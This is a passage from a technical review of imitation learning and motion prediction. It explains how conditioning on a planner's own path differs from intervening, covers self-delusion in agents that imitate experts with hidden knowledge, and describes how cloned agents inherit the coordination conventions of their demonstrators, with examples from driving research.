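$$p(y\mid x)=p(y\mid\mathrm{do}(x))\cdot\frac{\prod_t p(x_t\mid x_{<t},y_{<t})}{p(x)} .$$

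The fraction is large for partner behaviour that would have led a recorded driver to take path $x$, and small for other behaviour. Conditioning therefore shifts probability towards partners who made the path look reasonable. The two quantities are equal if the recorded driver's choices did not depend on what the partner did.

### Two cars and a crossing point

Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, calculated both quantities in a simulation. A human-driven car and a robot car each start 15 m from the point where their paths cross, the human at 8 m/s and the robot at 5 m/s. The car that would reach the crossing sooner at its current speed has right of way and drives on, while the other aims to stop there. Over ten steps of 0.2 seconds, both normally follow the Intelligent Driver Model, with random variation in their acceleration.

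The human starts with right of way because they are 1.9 seconds from the crossing and the robot is 3 seconds away. But the robot plans to accelerate at 5 m/s² until it reaches 10 m/s, which would get it to the crossing in 1.75 seconds, an eighth of a second before the human if the human holds a steady speed.

Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka forced the robot along the planned path and simulated the human's response 10,000 times to find out what happens if the robot carries out the plan. For the conditional distribution, they weighted each run by how probable the robot's path would have been under the ordinary driving rules. These weights are the fraction in the equation above. A car without right of way would normally brake near the crossing, so the runs in which the human slows early get the most weight.

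The conditional distribution describes a human who knows the robot's plan in advance, so the human always yields and the cars never collide. When the robot executes the plan, the human sometimes drives on, and some runs end in a collision. Even the humans who yield start to brake much later than the conditional distribution predicts. If the human holds 8 m/s, the robot gains right of way only after about 0.75 seconds, when the human is 9 m from the crossing.

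The simulation shows how the error arises, but it is a poor guide to the error's size on real roads, because the random variation in acceleration has a standard deviation of 4 m/s², four times the maximum acceleration the driving model would choose.

### Accuracy on recordings favours the wrong model

*Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues, 2021) introduced the name "conditional behaviour prediction" for predicting one driver's path from another's. To answer the question "If I take action X, what will agent B do?", Tolstaya and colleagues trained a network on 18 years' worth of continuous driving data. In training, the network usually received the whole path that one car went on to take, and learned to predict the paths of the others. This lowered its average error by 10%, which Tolstaya and colleagues took as confirmation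 that the network was using the extra information.

It was, but the lower error does not show that the model answers their question. In the roundabout example, 96% of the partners in recorded bold entries yield. A model that predicts 96% has an average logarithmic loss of 0.16 on those recordings, and a model that predicts the correct interventional figure of 70% has a loss of 0.39. The model that would cause more crashes looks more than twice as good. In general, the expected advantage of the conditional model on recorded data is

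$$\mathbb E_{x}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\big\|\,p(y\mid\mathrm{do}(x))\big)\ge 0 ,$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. More recordings only bring a model closer to $p(y\mid x)$.

*MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023) measured this advantage in one system, a prediction model from Waymo. The model generates all the paths together in half-second steps, and at each step every road user responds to what the others have done so far. To predict a reaction, the researchers fixed one car's path and let the model generate the rest. They also built a version in which the other road users could see the fixed car's whole future path from the start. This version was more accurate, but the researchers attribute most of its advantage to predictions that would make no sense as reactions.

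One example is a self-driving car that has stopped behind another vehicle. In recordings, the car behind moves forward once the car in front has moved. A model that is given the whole plan can therefore infer from a plan to drive forward that the car in front will leave, and rate the plan as safe. In reality, the self-driving car would run into the car in front.

Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka found a similar leak in Trajectron++, a prediction model that accepts a robot's planned path. The model receives the plan step by step as it generates the partner's motion, and this is harmless. But it also receives a summary of the entire plan at the start, when it draws a random variable representing the partner's general intention. They compared the original model with a version in which they blocked this leak.

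| Model | Measure | No plan | Plan up to each step | Whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolstaya and colleagues | distance error (lower is better) | 3.49 | – | 3.14 |
| MotionLM | soft mAP, a precision score (higher is better) | 0.395 | 0.410 | 0.427 |
| Trajectron++ | negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 1.86 | 1.77 | 1.61 |

The two versions of Trajectron++ with a plan had almost equal distance errors, but the one with the leak would rank higher in a benchmark based on likelihood.

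### A test for leaks from the future

A partner cannot respond to something the robot has not yet done. Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka used this fact to design a test that needs only recorded data. They divided the robot's six-second path into three two-second segments and calculated how much each one helped Trajectron++ predict the partner's motion in the first two seconds. If the model represents the robot's path as an intervention, the two later segments should contribute nothing.

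To divide the credit, they used the Shapley value, a formula from cooperative game theory for sharing a joint result among contributors. The value of segment $i$ is its average contribution over all combinations $S$ of the other segments:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|S|}}\big[\nu(S\cup\{i\})-\nu(S)\big].$$

Here $N$ is the set of segments, $n=3$, and $\nu(S)$ is the quality of the prediction when the model receives only the segments in $S$ as they really happened. The missing segments are replaced with paths sampled from a version of the model that receives no plan.

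In the original model, the three segments reduced the average distance error by 0.0148, 0.0049 and 0.0044, so nearly 40% of the benefit came from actions the robot had not yet taken. With the shortcut blocked, the reductions were 0.0053, 0.0000 and 0.0000. The average reductions are small, but they varied widely between scenes (the standard deviation for the first segment was 0.084), which is expected if the leak matters only in the minority of scenes where cars interact closely.

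The test can miss a leak within a segment, such as a reaction in the first second to something planned for the next. This may be why blocking the shortcut also cut the value of the first segment by almost two thirds. Passing the test also does not show that the model can predict reactions to plans unlike any in the recordings, because it has no examples of how partners respond to them. Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka call the absence of leaks only a basic requirement and recommend a separate detector for unfamiliar plans.

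One argument for giving a model the whole plan at once is that step-by-step generation has drawbacks. Tolstaya and colleagues avoided it because errors can accumulate and because it relies on random samples whose variety is hard to control. But MotionLM generates paths step by step and still ranked first on Waymo's benchmark for interacting road users, which weakens that objection.

### Taking one's own action as evidence

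Generating reactions step by step prevents information about the future from leaking into them, but it does not account for facts that the recorded driver knew and the recording omits. Such a fact is a hidden common cause if it influenced both the driver's action and what happened next. Seff and colleagues therefore say that their method approximates an intervention only if there are no hidden common causes.

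The same difficulty affects any agent that remembers its past actions and chooses the next one by predicting what the demonstrator would do. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains it with an example of two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The recorded expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. An agent that has learned to predict the expert lacks this information, so it picks a box at random. It then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, because the expert always did, an error the paper calls self-delusion.

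When a partner replaces the boxes, the error can persist despite contrary evidence. Suppose two drivers repeatedly meet at a narrow bridge. Half of all partners are courteous and half are assertive. The demonstrator, a local, knows each partner's type and goes first 90% of the time with courteous partners and 10% of the time with assertive ones. When the demonstrator goes first, courteous partners give way 80% of the time and assertive ones 30%. The recordings show who went first and who gave way, but not the partner's type.

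An agent trained on them meets a new partner and has no idea which type it is. It goes first, as it would half the time, and the partner does not give way. Let $\theta$ be the partner's type, $a$ the agent's action and $o$ the partner's response. A model that treats its own action like a recorded one calculates

$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a),$$

which puts the odds that the partner is courteous at $0.9\times0.2$ to $0.1\times0.7$, a probability of 72%. But the agent's action came from the agent's own guess and contains no information about the partner. The correct calculation leaves it out:

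$$P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a).$$

The odds are then 0.2 to 0.7, and the probability is 22%. The partner has just refused to give way, yet the deluded agent is now more confident that the partner is a courteous driver. At the next meeting it goes first with probability 68%, compared with 28% for an agent that calculated correctly.

Ortega and colleagues ran a comparable experiment with a five-armed slot machine. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time and each other arm 10%. An agent imitated this expert for 20 rounds. It treated its own actions as evidence in three runs, and in two of them it settled mainly on a wrong arm. In three other runs it treated its actions as interventions, and it explored more and came to favour the best arm.

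Six runs are weak evidence by themselves, but the arithmetic explains the pattern. Each pull multiplies the deluded agent's odds that the arm is the best by $0.6/0.1=6$, and winning nothing divides them by only 3. So these odds double every time the agent pulls the arm and wins nothing.

Larger models and more recordings do not correct this, because the deluded agent's predictions are already exactly right for the expert. It helps to have an expert who knows the hidden fact state the right action while the agent acts. Ortega and colleagues note that this resembles DAgger, but point out that DAgger's advantage shrinks as a clone gets better at predicting the expert, whereas here the expert's input remains necessary however good the predictions are. When they wrote, training such an agent from recordings alone was an open problem. If the agent goes first where the recorded driver waited, the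 trainer cannot simply continue with another recording in which the driver went, because that driver probably faced a different type of partner.

### When the problem disappears

If the recordings contain everything that the demonstrator responded to, there is no hidden common cause. Once the agent knows that the partner is courteous, its own action can tell it nothing more about the partner's type, and

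$$P(o\mid\theta,a)=P(o\mid\theta,\mathrm{do}(a)).$$

The problem also disappears if the demonstrator ignores the hidden fact. If a visitor goes first equally often with both types of partner, the visitor's recorded actions give no information about the partner's type. The problem fades if the partner's behaviour soon reveals the type, because that evidence outweighs whatever the agent wrongly inferred from its own action.

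Even if a model includes the common causes, conditioning on the robot's whole future path can give wrong predictions. In the two-car simulation, each car responds only to visible positions and speeds, so nothing is hidden. The conditional prediction is still wrong because the later part of the robot's path would normally depend on what the human did earlier. A model that predicts reactions to a plan therefore has to work forwards in time as well as include the common causes.

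Even an agent without a memory may not be safe, because its current speed or a dashboard light can reveal its last action.

### How strongly recorded actions reflect hidden facts

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, define the delusion as a divergence between the policy of an expert who knows the hidden state $s$ and the predictions of a model that does not:

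$$\lambda=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(a\mid s)\,\big\|\,p(a)\big)=\sum_a p(a\mid s)\log\frac{p(a\mid s)}{p(a)} .$$

At the bridge, $\lambda$ is 0.37 for either type of partner. It would be 0 if the demonstrator treated both types alike and 0.69 if the demonstrator always went first with courteous partners and never with assertive ones. $\lambda$ measures how much the recorded actions reveal about the hidden fact, not how harmful a mistake would be, so its value could be the same whether a mistake wastes a second at a bridge or causes a crash.

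Their experiment used a simulated padlock with 15 switches. Ten of the correct settings were the same in every game and five changed at random. The recorded experts knew all 15, so they never had to try again. A small transformer trained on these games learned to predict that the lock would open once the last switches were flipped, even when it had guessed the settings. Douglas and colleagues then trained it further on its own games, with the failures labelled as failures. The delusion, which they measured here by comparing the predicted and true chances that the lock was open, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The further training improved the model's predictions but did not give it the code, so its success rate barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%.

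Douglas and colleagues describe a related problem in which the hidden fact is how well the player will act later. In one of their games, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart at the start wins half the time whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, two thirds of the winners started with a heart. A model that imitates these winners will therefore usually start with a heart, as if a random player would make the remaining moves, although it could win every time by choosing three diamonds.

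They prove that repeatedly retraining the model on its own successful games eventually leads to optimal play, provided that the model starts with some chance of taking every action. The proof assumes a fixed environment, which here means that the partner population stays the same.

### Planners that predict reactions to their own plans

In driving research, the ego vehicle is the planner's own car, and an ego-conditioned prediction is one that takes that car's plan into account. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) notes that benchmarks usually score predictions made without any plan and argues that planners need ego-conditioned ones. An ego-conditioned system may estimate either $p(y\mid x)$ or $p(y\mid\mathrm{do}(x))$, depending on how the plan enters the model.

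Several recent systems make predictions that correspond to an intervention. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) applies a learned model of driver behaviour to every car in a scene, then replaces one car's path and lets the others respond. *INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2026) does much the same with SMART, a model that generates traffic step by step. After each step, it overwrites the ego vehicle's move with the planned one. The paper calls this "exact conditioning", but exact conditioning would also change the probability of the other cars' earlier behaviour in light of the later plan. Overwriting the moves drops the factors for $x_t$ from the product, which is what $\mathrm{do}(x)$ means. This estimates the plan's effect correctly only if SMART has learned the right responses and no unrecorded factor influenced both the ego vehicle's moves and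 the other cars' behaviour.

In INTERACT, replacing such predictions with ones that ignored the car's plan lowered the planner's score on 30 lane-change scenarios from 89.07 to 84.71 out of 100, mostly because the car made less progress. The same change made almost no difference on a general set of difficult scenes (85.35 against 85.49). The planner predicts reactions for only five candidate manoeuvres, then adjusts each path slightly, with a penalty for moving away from the original. Without the penalty, the car made more progress but its time gaps were less safe, because it relied on reactions that the model had predicted for a different path.

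Interventional prediction does not by itself prevent overconfidence. In *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026) also used SMART, and predicted each step of the other cars' motion from the ego vehicle's path up to that step only. They compared their planner with simplified versions built on the same predictor, including one that considered only the most probable reaction and one that did not update the probabilities of different reactions as the plan unfolded. The full planner had no collisions in 20 simulated merges from an on-ramp. The three simplified versions that took the plan into account had three to five each, because they overestimated how readily other drivers would yield. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a planner also has to consider less convenient reactions, such as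 other drivers not yielding.

The full planner sometimes edges towards a gap and observes whether the other driver makes room. This is a legitimate way to learn a partner's type, since the evidence comes from the partner's response. Self-delusion is still possible, because SMART also receives the ego vehicle's past movements. If human drivers edge forward mainly when they have already made eye contact, the model could infer from the edging alone that the other driver is cooperative. In the tests with uncooperative drivers, the predicted probability that they would keep going rose quickly, so their observed behaviour seems to have outweighed any such effect. However, those drivers followed a rule-based model and could not make eye contact.

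*Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates other drivers' reactions instead of learning them from recordings. Its planner, BIBeR, starts with predictions that ignore its own plan, then repeatedly adjusts each driver's probabilities towards paths that score well against everyone else's. The resulting reactions follow from the assumption that other drivers want progress, comfort and no collisions, and are neither conditional predictions nor measured effects. While driving, if a car's observed motion fits the original prediction better than the calculated reaction, BIBeR gives the reaction less weight and drives more cautiously.

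World models, which generate video of what a car's camera would see after a planned manoeuvre, are closer to plain conditioning. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested two of them on dashcam footage from just before real accidents. Both often generated a future without the collision, because nearly all the driving in their training data had ended safely. The paper's own model, trained on 6,194 crash clips alongside ordinary driving, anticipated collisions better. But it receives the whole planned path at once and generates the frames together, so its design allows a later part of the plan to influence an earlier reaction. Crash videos add outcomes that were missing from the data, but they don't separate the effects of a plan from its causes.

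None of these comparisons isolates the error that Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka described. Isolating it would require running the same planner in closed loop with two versions of one predictor, one with access to the later part of the plan and one without, and comparing the number of collisions.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, argue that even a good action-conditioned model does not establish how the world would respond to an action that nobody took. They recommend stating the causal assumptions and, where possible, supporting them with interactive simulation or controlled experiments. In a simple test-track experiment, a car could decide by coin toss whether to wait or edge forward. Its choice would then not depend on the other driver's earlier behavior or on any hidden factor, so $p(y\mid x)$ and $p(y\mid\mathrm{do}(x))$ would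 be the same for that choice, and the recordings would show directly how people react to it.

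## Conventions the imitator inherits from its demonstrators

A clone can have complete data, copy every action correctly, and respond to the right cues, yet still collide with people who follow another convention, as the Bordeaux clone did with the walker who kept left.

### Several good answers to one problem

The standard account of conventions comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1969 analysed them as arbitrary, self-perpetuating solutions to a coordination problem that keeps recurring. The corridor encounter is one such problem. In this passing game, both walkers score 1 if they get past each other and 0 if they collide:

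| | Partner keeps right | Partner keeps left |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent keeps right** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent keeps left** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The game has three equilibria: both walkers keep right, both keep left, or each tosses a coin to pick a side and they collide half the time.

Lewis's definition of a convention, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), requires more than an equilibrium. Everyone in a group must follow some regularity, expect the others to follow it, and have roughly the same preferences about the outcomes. Everyone must also want the last person to conform if all the others do, and there must be an alternative regularity that they would want everyone to follow if nearly everyone else already did. All of this must be common knowledge in the group. Tossing a coin to choose a side is therefore not a convention, because a walker who meets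 a coin-tosser gets past half the time whichever side either of them prefers.

In the corridor, each participant wants the others to conform, whereas a chess player is glad if the opponent departs from best play. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, use this difference to explain why self-play works for games like Go. In a two-player zero-sum game, a policy from any equilibrium is safe against every opponent, so it does not matter which equilibrium training finds. In the passing game, everyone keeping right and everyone keeping left are separate equilibria, and a player from one collides every time with a player from the other. Lerer and Peysakhovich call two conventions incompatible if it is not an equilibrium for one participant to follow the first while the others follow the second.

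Philosophers have disputed most parts of Lewis's definition. One objection, by Tyler Burge, bears directly on imitation. Burge imagines an isolated society whose members believe that theirs is the only possible language, and he argues that their language is still conventional. Recordings of such a group would contain no sign that its habits could have been different.

### What a clone learns from a group's habit

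Suppose the demonstrators in every recorded pair pass each other on the right. An agent trained to imitate them will always keep right. It will make no errors on the training data or on held-out recordings from the same group, but it will collide with every partner who keeps left.

Now suppose the recordings are mixed. Each recorded pair has settled on a side and never collides, but 90% of the pairs pass on the right and 10% on the left. A clone without memory cannot tell which kind of partner it is facing, so it keeps right 90% of the time. It fails 10% of the time with right-passers and 90% of the time with left-passers. With a copy of itself it fails whenever the two choose different sides, which happens with probability

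$$0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.9=0.18 .$$

The recorded pairs never collided, yet two clones of them collide in 18% of encounters. Cloning preserves how often each person goes right but not the correlation between the two people's choices. A Stanford AI Lab article on conventions illustrates this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which two friends try to throw the same hand. They cannot communicate, so the probability of any combination of throws is the product $p(a_1)\,p(a_2)$. If each picks at random, they match a third of the time.

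An engineer could make the clone always choose the more common side. It would then never collide with right-passers or its own copies, but it would always fail with left-passers. Its failure rate with the recorded population would drop from 18% to 10%.

More recordings of the same group do not help the clone with a new group. Increasing the data from 100 pairs to 10,000 reduces the standard error of the estimated share of right-passers from 3 percentage points to 0.3, but the clone's failure rate with left-passers only gets closer to 90%. Asking the demonstrator what to do, as in DAgger, does not help either. At the junction, a driver could correctly say what they would do if the other car failed to yield. But a walker from Bordeaux, asked what to do about an oncoming stranger, says to keep right, which fails if the stranger is a left-passer.

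If everyone in the new group keeps to the same side, though, the imitator would need to watch only one of them pass to learn which side.

### Separating skill from convention

In *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021) distinguish behaviour that the rules of a task require from behaviour that depends on a convention between partners. In basketball, dribbling is useful with any team, but pointing down signals a bounce pass only to teammates who have agreed on it.

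An experiment tested how people use conventions in a game with four levers. Two players each pull a lever without talking, and they score only if they choose the same lever and it is a good one. In some rounds only one lever is good, so the rules determine the answer. In others two levers are equally good, so the players need a convention. Twenty-three pairs played with the partners in separate rooms, and each player saw the other's choice after each attempt. The pairs had five attempts at three versions of the game, then moved on to three new versions.

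On the first attempt, the pairs did well when only one lever was good and worse when two were. In the second set, they did much better when the two good levers were the same as before than when they were a new combination, because they had carried over their earlier agreement. A clone trained on one pair's later rounds would inherit that pair's lever, and in the recordings that choice would look as necessary as choosing the only good lever.

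Shih and colleagues then built agents with separate components for the task and for each partner. For partner $i$, the agent's policy is

$$\pi_i(a\mid s)=\frac{1}{Z_i}\,g^t(a\mid s)\,g^p_i(a\mid z),$$

where $g^t$ is the task component, $g^p_i$ is the component for that partner, $z$ is a summary of the situation that the task component passes on, and $Z_i$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A penalty keeps the task component close to the average of the agent's policies across its $n$ training partners:

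$$D(s)=\sum_a\Big|\,g^t(a\mid s)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\pi_i(a\mid s)\Big| .$$

Suppose two of eight levers are good and half the training partners use each one. The task component learns to give each good lever a probability of one half and the rest zero. With a new partner, the agent keeps this component and starts with a blank partner component, so its first guess is right half the time. If the agent also had to relearn the task, its first guess would be right one time in eight.

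Agents with this penalty generally adapted to new partners fastest in tests with the lever game, a block-placing game and a small version of the card game Hanabi. The block-placing game requires both kinds of knowledge. One player sees a target pattern and controls a red block, while the other controls a blue block and has to work out where it goes. The first player might open by placing the red block horizontally opposite the blue block's target, a signal that only a partner who knows the convention can use.

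The test partners were programs, although in one experiment they followed policies derived from the human players' choices. The agents also learned from rewards and always knew which partner they were playing with, two advantages that a clone lacks.

The method can separate skill from convention only if the training partners have different conventions. Shih and colleagues reason that if many partners all take the same action, the task probably requires it. If all the partners came from Bordeaux, the task component would learn keeping right as a requirement of the task, just like avoiding walls. Their theory also assumes that a partner's choice in one situation is independent of the same partner's choices in others. This assumption fits arbitrary levers better than traffic, where a driver who keeps left on one street will keep left on the next.

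### A few observations and a simulator

Lerer and Peysakhovich give an agent two sources of knowledge: a simulator in which it can practise, and a small sample of situations and actions from the group it will join. Practice alone can produce a skilled agent with the wrong convention, and the sample is too small to teach the whole task by cloning. Their method, observationally augmented self-play, combines the two. In simulation, each participant $i$ maximises

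$$J_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})+\lambda\sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal D_i}\log\pi_i(a\mid s),$$

where $J_i$ is its expected reward, $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the other participants' policies, $\mathcal D_i$ is the sample of actions from participant $i$'s role, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the sample. The second term is the behavioural cloning objective.

The method assumes that the group is already playing an equilibrium. Many policies fit a handful of observations, but far fewer of them are equilibria. Ideally, the method would list every equilibrium and pick the one that makes the observations most probable. That is impossible in a large game, so it instead uses the observations to guide self-play towards the right equilibrium.

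Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that this can work for a simpler procedure, in which two players start with arbitrary policies and take turns switching to a best response. The observations change only the starting policies. The proof covers games in which the procedure always converges and in which, if one player moves closer to a convention, the other's best response does too. In these games, the observations never shrink the set of starting policies that lead to the group's convention, and some observations enlarge it.

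The gain from a few observations can be modest. For example, a building might have three separate corridors, where the best response is to match the partner's side in each. If the starting policy picks a side at random for each corridor, the players end up keeping right in all three one time in eight. Seeing one person keep right in the first corridor raises this to one in four, but the other two corridors are still left to chance. A few observations can settle all the conventions only if something connects the situations, such as roads that join or a neural network that generalises from one to another.

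Giving the observations too much weight throughout training is also risky. Suppose five agents each choose A or B and score a point for every other agent that makes the same choice. If training forces one agent to play A, the other four can settle on B, which would not be an equilibrium if all five were free to choose. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore suggest reducing $\lambda$ over time, although a constant value of 1 caused no problems in their experiments.

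The first experiment was a traffic game in which ten agents drove around a grid. Each agent saw only its surroundings, scored 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 5 for hitting another agent. Across 20 training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. An agent from one kind of group did badly among nine agents from the other. Twenty observations, two from each of the ten agents, were enough for the new method to learn which side to drive on. Cloning from the same observations did not produce a competent driver.

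In the second experiment, the agents needed a shared language. A speaker knew which of three landmarks was the goal and sent one of 20 symbols to a listener, who had to reach it. With a different symbol for each landmark, there are $20\times19\times18=6{,}840$ possible languages, and pairs that had trained separately could not understand each other. Cloning alone was enough for the speaker, whose task is purely a convention. It failed badly for the listener, who also has to navigate, while the combined method did well with relatively few observations. The comparison shows, in a single game, the two components that Shih and colleagues later separated.

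In the third experiment, a version of the game Stag Hunt, two agents moved around an 8×8 grid. Each could collect plants worth 1 point, or both could step on a stag at the same moment for 5 points each. Stepping on the stag alone earned nothing. Agents trained by ordinary self-play never learned to hunt, because early in training the partner is too unreliable for hunting to be worthwhile. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore had to change the rewards to produce hunting partners for the test. Cloning alone was again not enough, but with a moderate number of observations of these partners, the paper's method often learned to hunt in the original game. It also scored higher than two agents trained together by ordinary self-play.

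Here the recorded convention is also better than the alternative. By Lewis's definition, foraging for plants may not even be a convention, because a forager does not care whether the other person forages too. Lerer and Peysakhovich use "convention" for any one of several equilibria.

### Are people at equilibrium?

All the groups in these experiments consisted of trained agents whose behaviour had become nearly stable. Carroll and colleagues object that people's behaviour may not be as stable, because people play imperfectly.

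Two small decision trees illustrate the danger of expecting a human partner to play optimally. In the competitive tree, the agent expects 3 points and gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative tree, it expects 8 points and gets only 1 after the human's mistake. The same thing can happen in the kitchen game. Suppose the best plan is for the human to add an onion to a pot while the agent delivers a finished soup, but the human is clearly about to fetch a plate for the soup. An agent that expects best play still assumes the human will add the onion, so it will go for a plate too.

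The objection matters less for some conventions than for others. Nearly everyone on a public road keeps to the same side, and a driver who changed sides alone would be worse off. It is easy to see which side that is, even though drivers make mistakes. But how long a cook takes to turn round, or whether they notice an empty pot, is not a choice between equilibria. The self-play partners in Lerer and Peysakhovich's method are as fast and attentive as training can make them, so an agent could learn the group's convention and still misjudge how fast and attentive its members are.

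### From Boston to Singapore

Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, tried to move a driving policy to another country without any recordings from there. They cloned human drivers in 3,200 scenes from Boston and tested the clone in 800 nine-second scenes from Singapore, where it controlled every moving vehicle. The clone reached its goal in 42% of cases. Their method, NOMAD, then trained the policy through self-play on Singapore maps, with a penalty for straying from the clone. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal, with 0.75 deducted for a collision or for leaving the road. The success rate rose to between 87% and 94%, depending on which stage of training they selected.

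NOMAD uses no observations of Singapore drivers, but the map provides some of the same information. It contains the direction of traffic in each lane, and the simulator places cars and their goals on those lanes. Unlike the agents in the grid game, NOMAD's agents therefore do not have to find the local convention, driving on the left, by chance.

It would be easy to read the rise from 42% to about 90% as the cost of having the wrong conventions. The clones' results in their home cities suggest otherwise:

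| Clone trained in | Success at home | Success in the other city | Same, with the map mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 55.8% | 42.3% | 44.0% |
| Singapore | 55.5% | 36.7% | 38.2% |

The Boston clone failed in 44% of scenes in Boston, and moving it to Singapore added only 13.5 percentage points. About three quarters of its failure rate in Singapore was therefore already present in Boston. Wang and colleagues attribute cloning's weak results to the small amount of data and to compounding errors. Much of NOMAD's improvement must come from better basic driving.

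Wang and colleagues mirrored the Singapore maps so that traffic kept right, to find out how much of the remaining loss came from driving on a different side of the road. This recovered 1.7 of the 13.5 points. Mirroring Boston for the Singapore clone recovered 1.5 of 19 points. They conclude that other differences matter more, such as lane width, the shape of junctions and traffic density.

That is probably right for this test, but the test is not very sensitive to driving on the wrong side. The typical scene contains three vehicles, about half of them parked or waiting, so a car in the wrong lane often meets no other vehicle. Collisions contributed to only 3.9 points of the Boston clone's 57.7% failure rate in Singapore, while leaving the road contributed to 36 points. Some of those departures may also have been due to the wrong convention. In one example, a car trained in Singapore drifted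 to its left in Boston until it left the road. The mirrored maps may also have introduced oddities, since the clones drove slightly less like humans on them than on the originals.

Wang and colleagues also transferred a policy from Boston to Pittsburgh, two cities where traffic keeps right, and NOMAD helped about as much as before. Its benefit therefore does not depend on a change in driving side, but a clone that fails so often in Boston would probably gain from practice in any city.

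In a more informative comparison, the Boston clone received the same amount of self-play in Boston and was then tested in Singapore. It did better than the plain clone but stayed well below NOMAD, so practice on the local map adds something that general driving skill does not. But a policy that practises on the local map is exposed to both its road layout and its side of the road. Testing the policy that practised in Boston on the mirrored Singapore map would help to separate the two effects, because that policy drives much more competently than the clone.

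Local habits between drivers, such as who gives way at a merge, are the hardest part to assess. Adding 3,200 human recordings from Singapore to the training improved the results only modestly over NOMAD. This does not show that such habits matter little, because cars driven by the same policy agree on who gives way, even if no driver in Singapore follows the same convention. When the other cars replayed human recordings instead, NOMAD's success rate fell, though it stayed well above the clone's. Wang and colleagues suspect that some merges relied on the other car making room. Replayed cars cannot make room, so the drop does not show that the policy had the wrong habits either.

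Wang and colleagues also paired policies from five separate training runs and found almost no difference between self-play and cross-play. At one stage of training, both gave a success rate of 94.3%. The runs had evidently not invented private conventions. However, they all started from the same policy cloned from Boston driving data, so their agreement could come from shared Boston driving habits. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that maps do not capture local driving culture.

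### Recordings that mix conventions

Recordings from several groups at least show that there is more than one way to coordinate. In the grid experiments by Freihaut and colleagues, mixing several equilibria covered more situations and made the clones harder to exploit. But mixed recordings also cause the 18% collision rate in the passing game, and a clone that outputs a position instead of choosing a side can do even worse. Suppose half the recorded walkers move half a metre to the right and half move half a metre to the left. The single prediction with the smallest squared error is the average,

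$$0.5\times0.5+0.5\times(-0.5)=0,$$

which is to walk straight ahead. This is known as mode averaging. The opposite problem, mode collapse, occurs when the clone learns one of the strategies and loses the others.

*MIMIC-D* (Dong, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) avoids averaging by using diffusion models, which start with a random path and remove the noise step by step until it resembles a recorded one. Such a model can produce a path on the left or on the right without producing the path between them. Each robot runs its own model using only its own observations, which include information about the other robots. It carries out the first few steps of its path, then observes again and replans. In a hardware test, two robot arms had to lift a basket around an obstacle, which they could pass on either side. They succeeded in 19 of 20 trials.

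Dong and colleagues credit the coordination partly to training the models together with a shared loss. For two robots, that loss is

$$\mathcal L(\theta^1,\theta^2)=\mathcal L^1(\theta^1)+\mathcal L^2(\theta^2),$$

where $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ are the parameters of the two models. Changing $\theta^1$ has no effect on the second term, so each model learns the same thing as it would if trained alone on its own part of the recordings. The coordination more likely comes from watching the other robot and replanning. Two arms that each picked a side at random and never looked again would agree only about half the time.

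Replanning can also get the clones past each other in the passing game. If two of them block each other and both choose again, the second attempt fails 18% of the time, so about 3% of all encounters are still blocked after two attempts. As in the reciprocal dance, this works only if there is time to stop.

Teams can also differ in how they divide the work. Seo and Unhelkar (2025), in *Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations*, point out that most methods for imitating teams assume all the recordings come from one team policy. In their main example, teams differ in how their workers share the jobs at several conveyor belts. Their method, DTIL, assumes each worker has a current subtask in mind, which the recordings do not show. One part of the policy chooses the next subtask and another chooses actions to carry it out. Training alternates between inferring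 the subtasks that best explain the recordings and adjusting the policy through practice in the environment.

In the two-belt version, the demonstrators averaged 24.1, plain clones 9.6 and DTIL 16.8. Labelling the subtasks in 20% of the recordings raised DTIL's score to 21.6. On three other tasks, a method that also practised in the environment but had no subtasks scored about as well as DTIL without labels, so most of the improvement over cloning on those tasks seems to come from practice. Seo and Unhelkar note that the simpler method can score well by settling on one good strategy, which we could not tell from the score.

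DTIL's accuracy in identifying a team member's current subtask is more relevant to working with a new partner. With labels for a fifth of the recordings, it was right 57–78% of the time, compared with 25–50% for guessing. The teams were simulated, and the designers had to specify the number of subtasks in advance. The learned team members worked only with one another, so the experiments do not show whether they could use this ability to adjust to a stranger.

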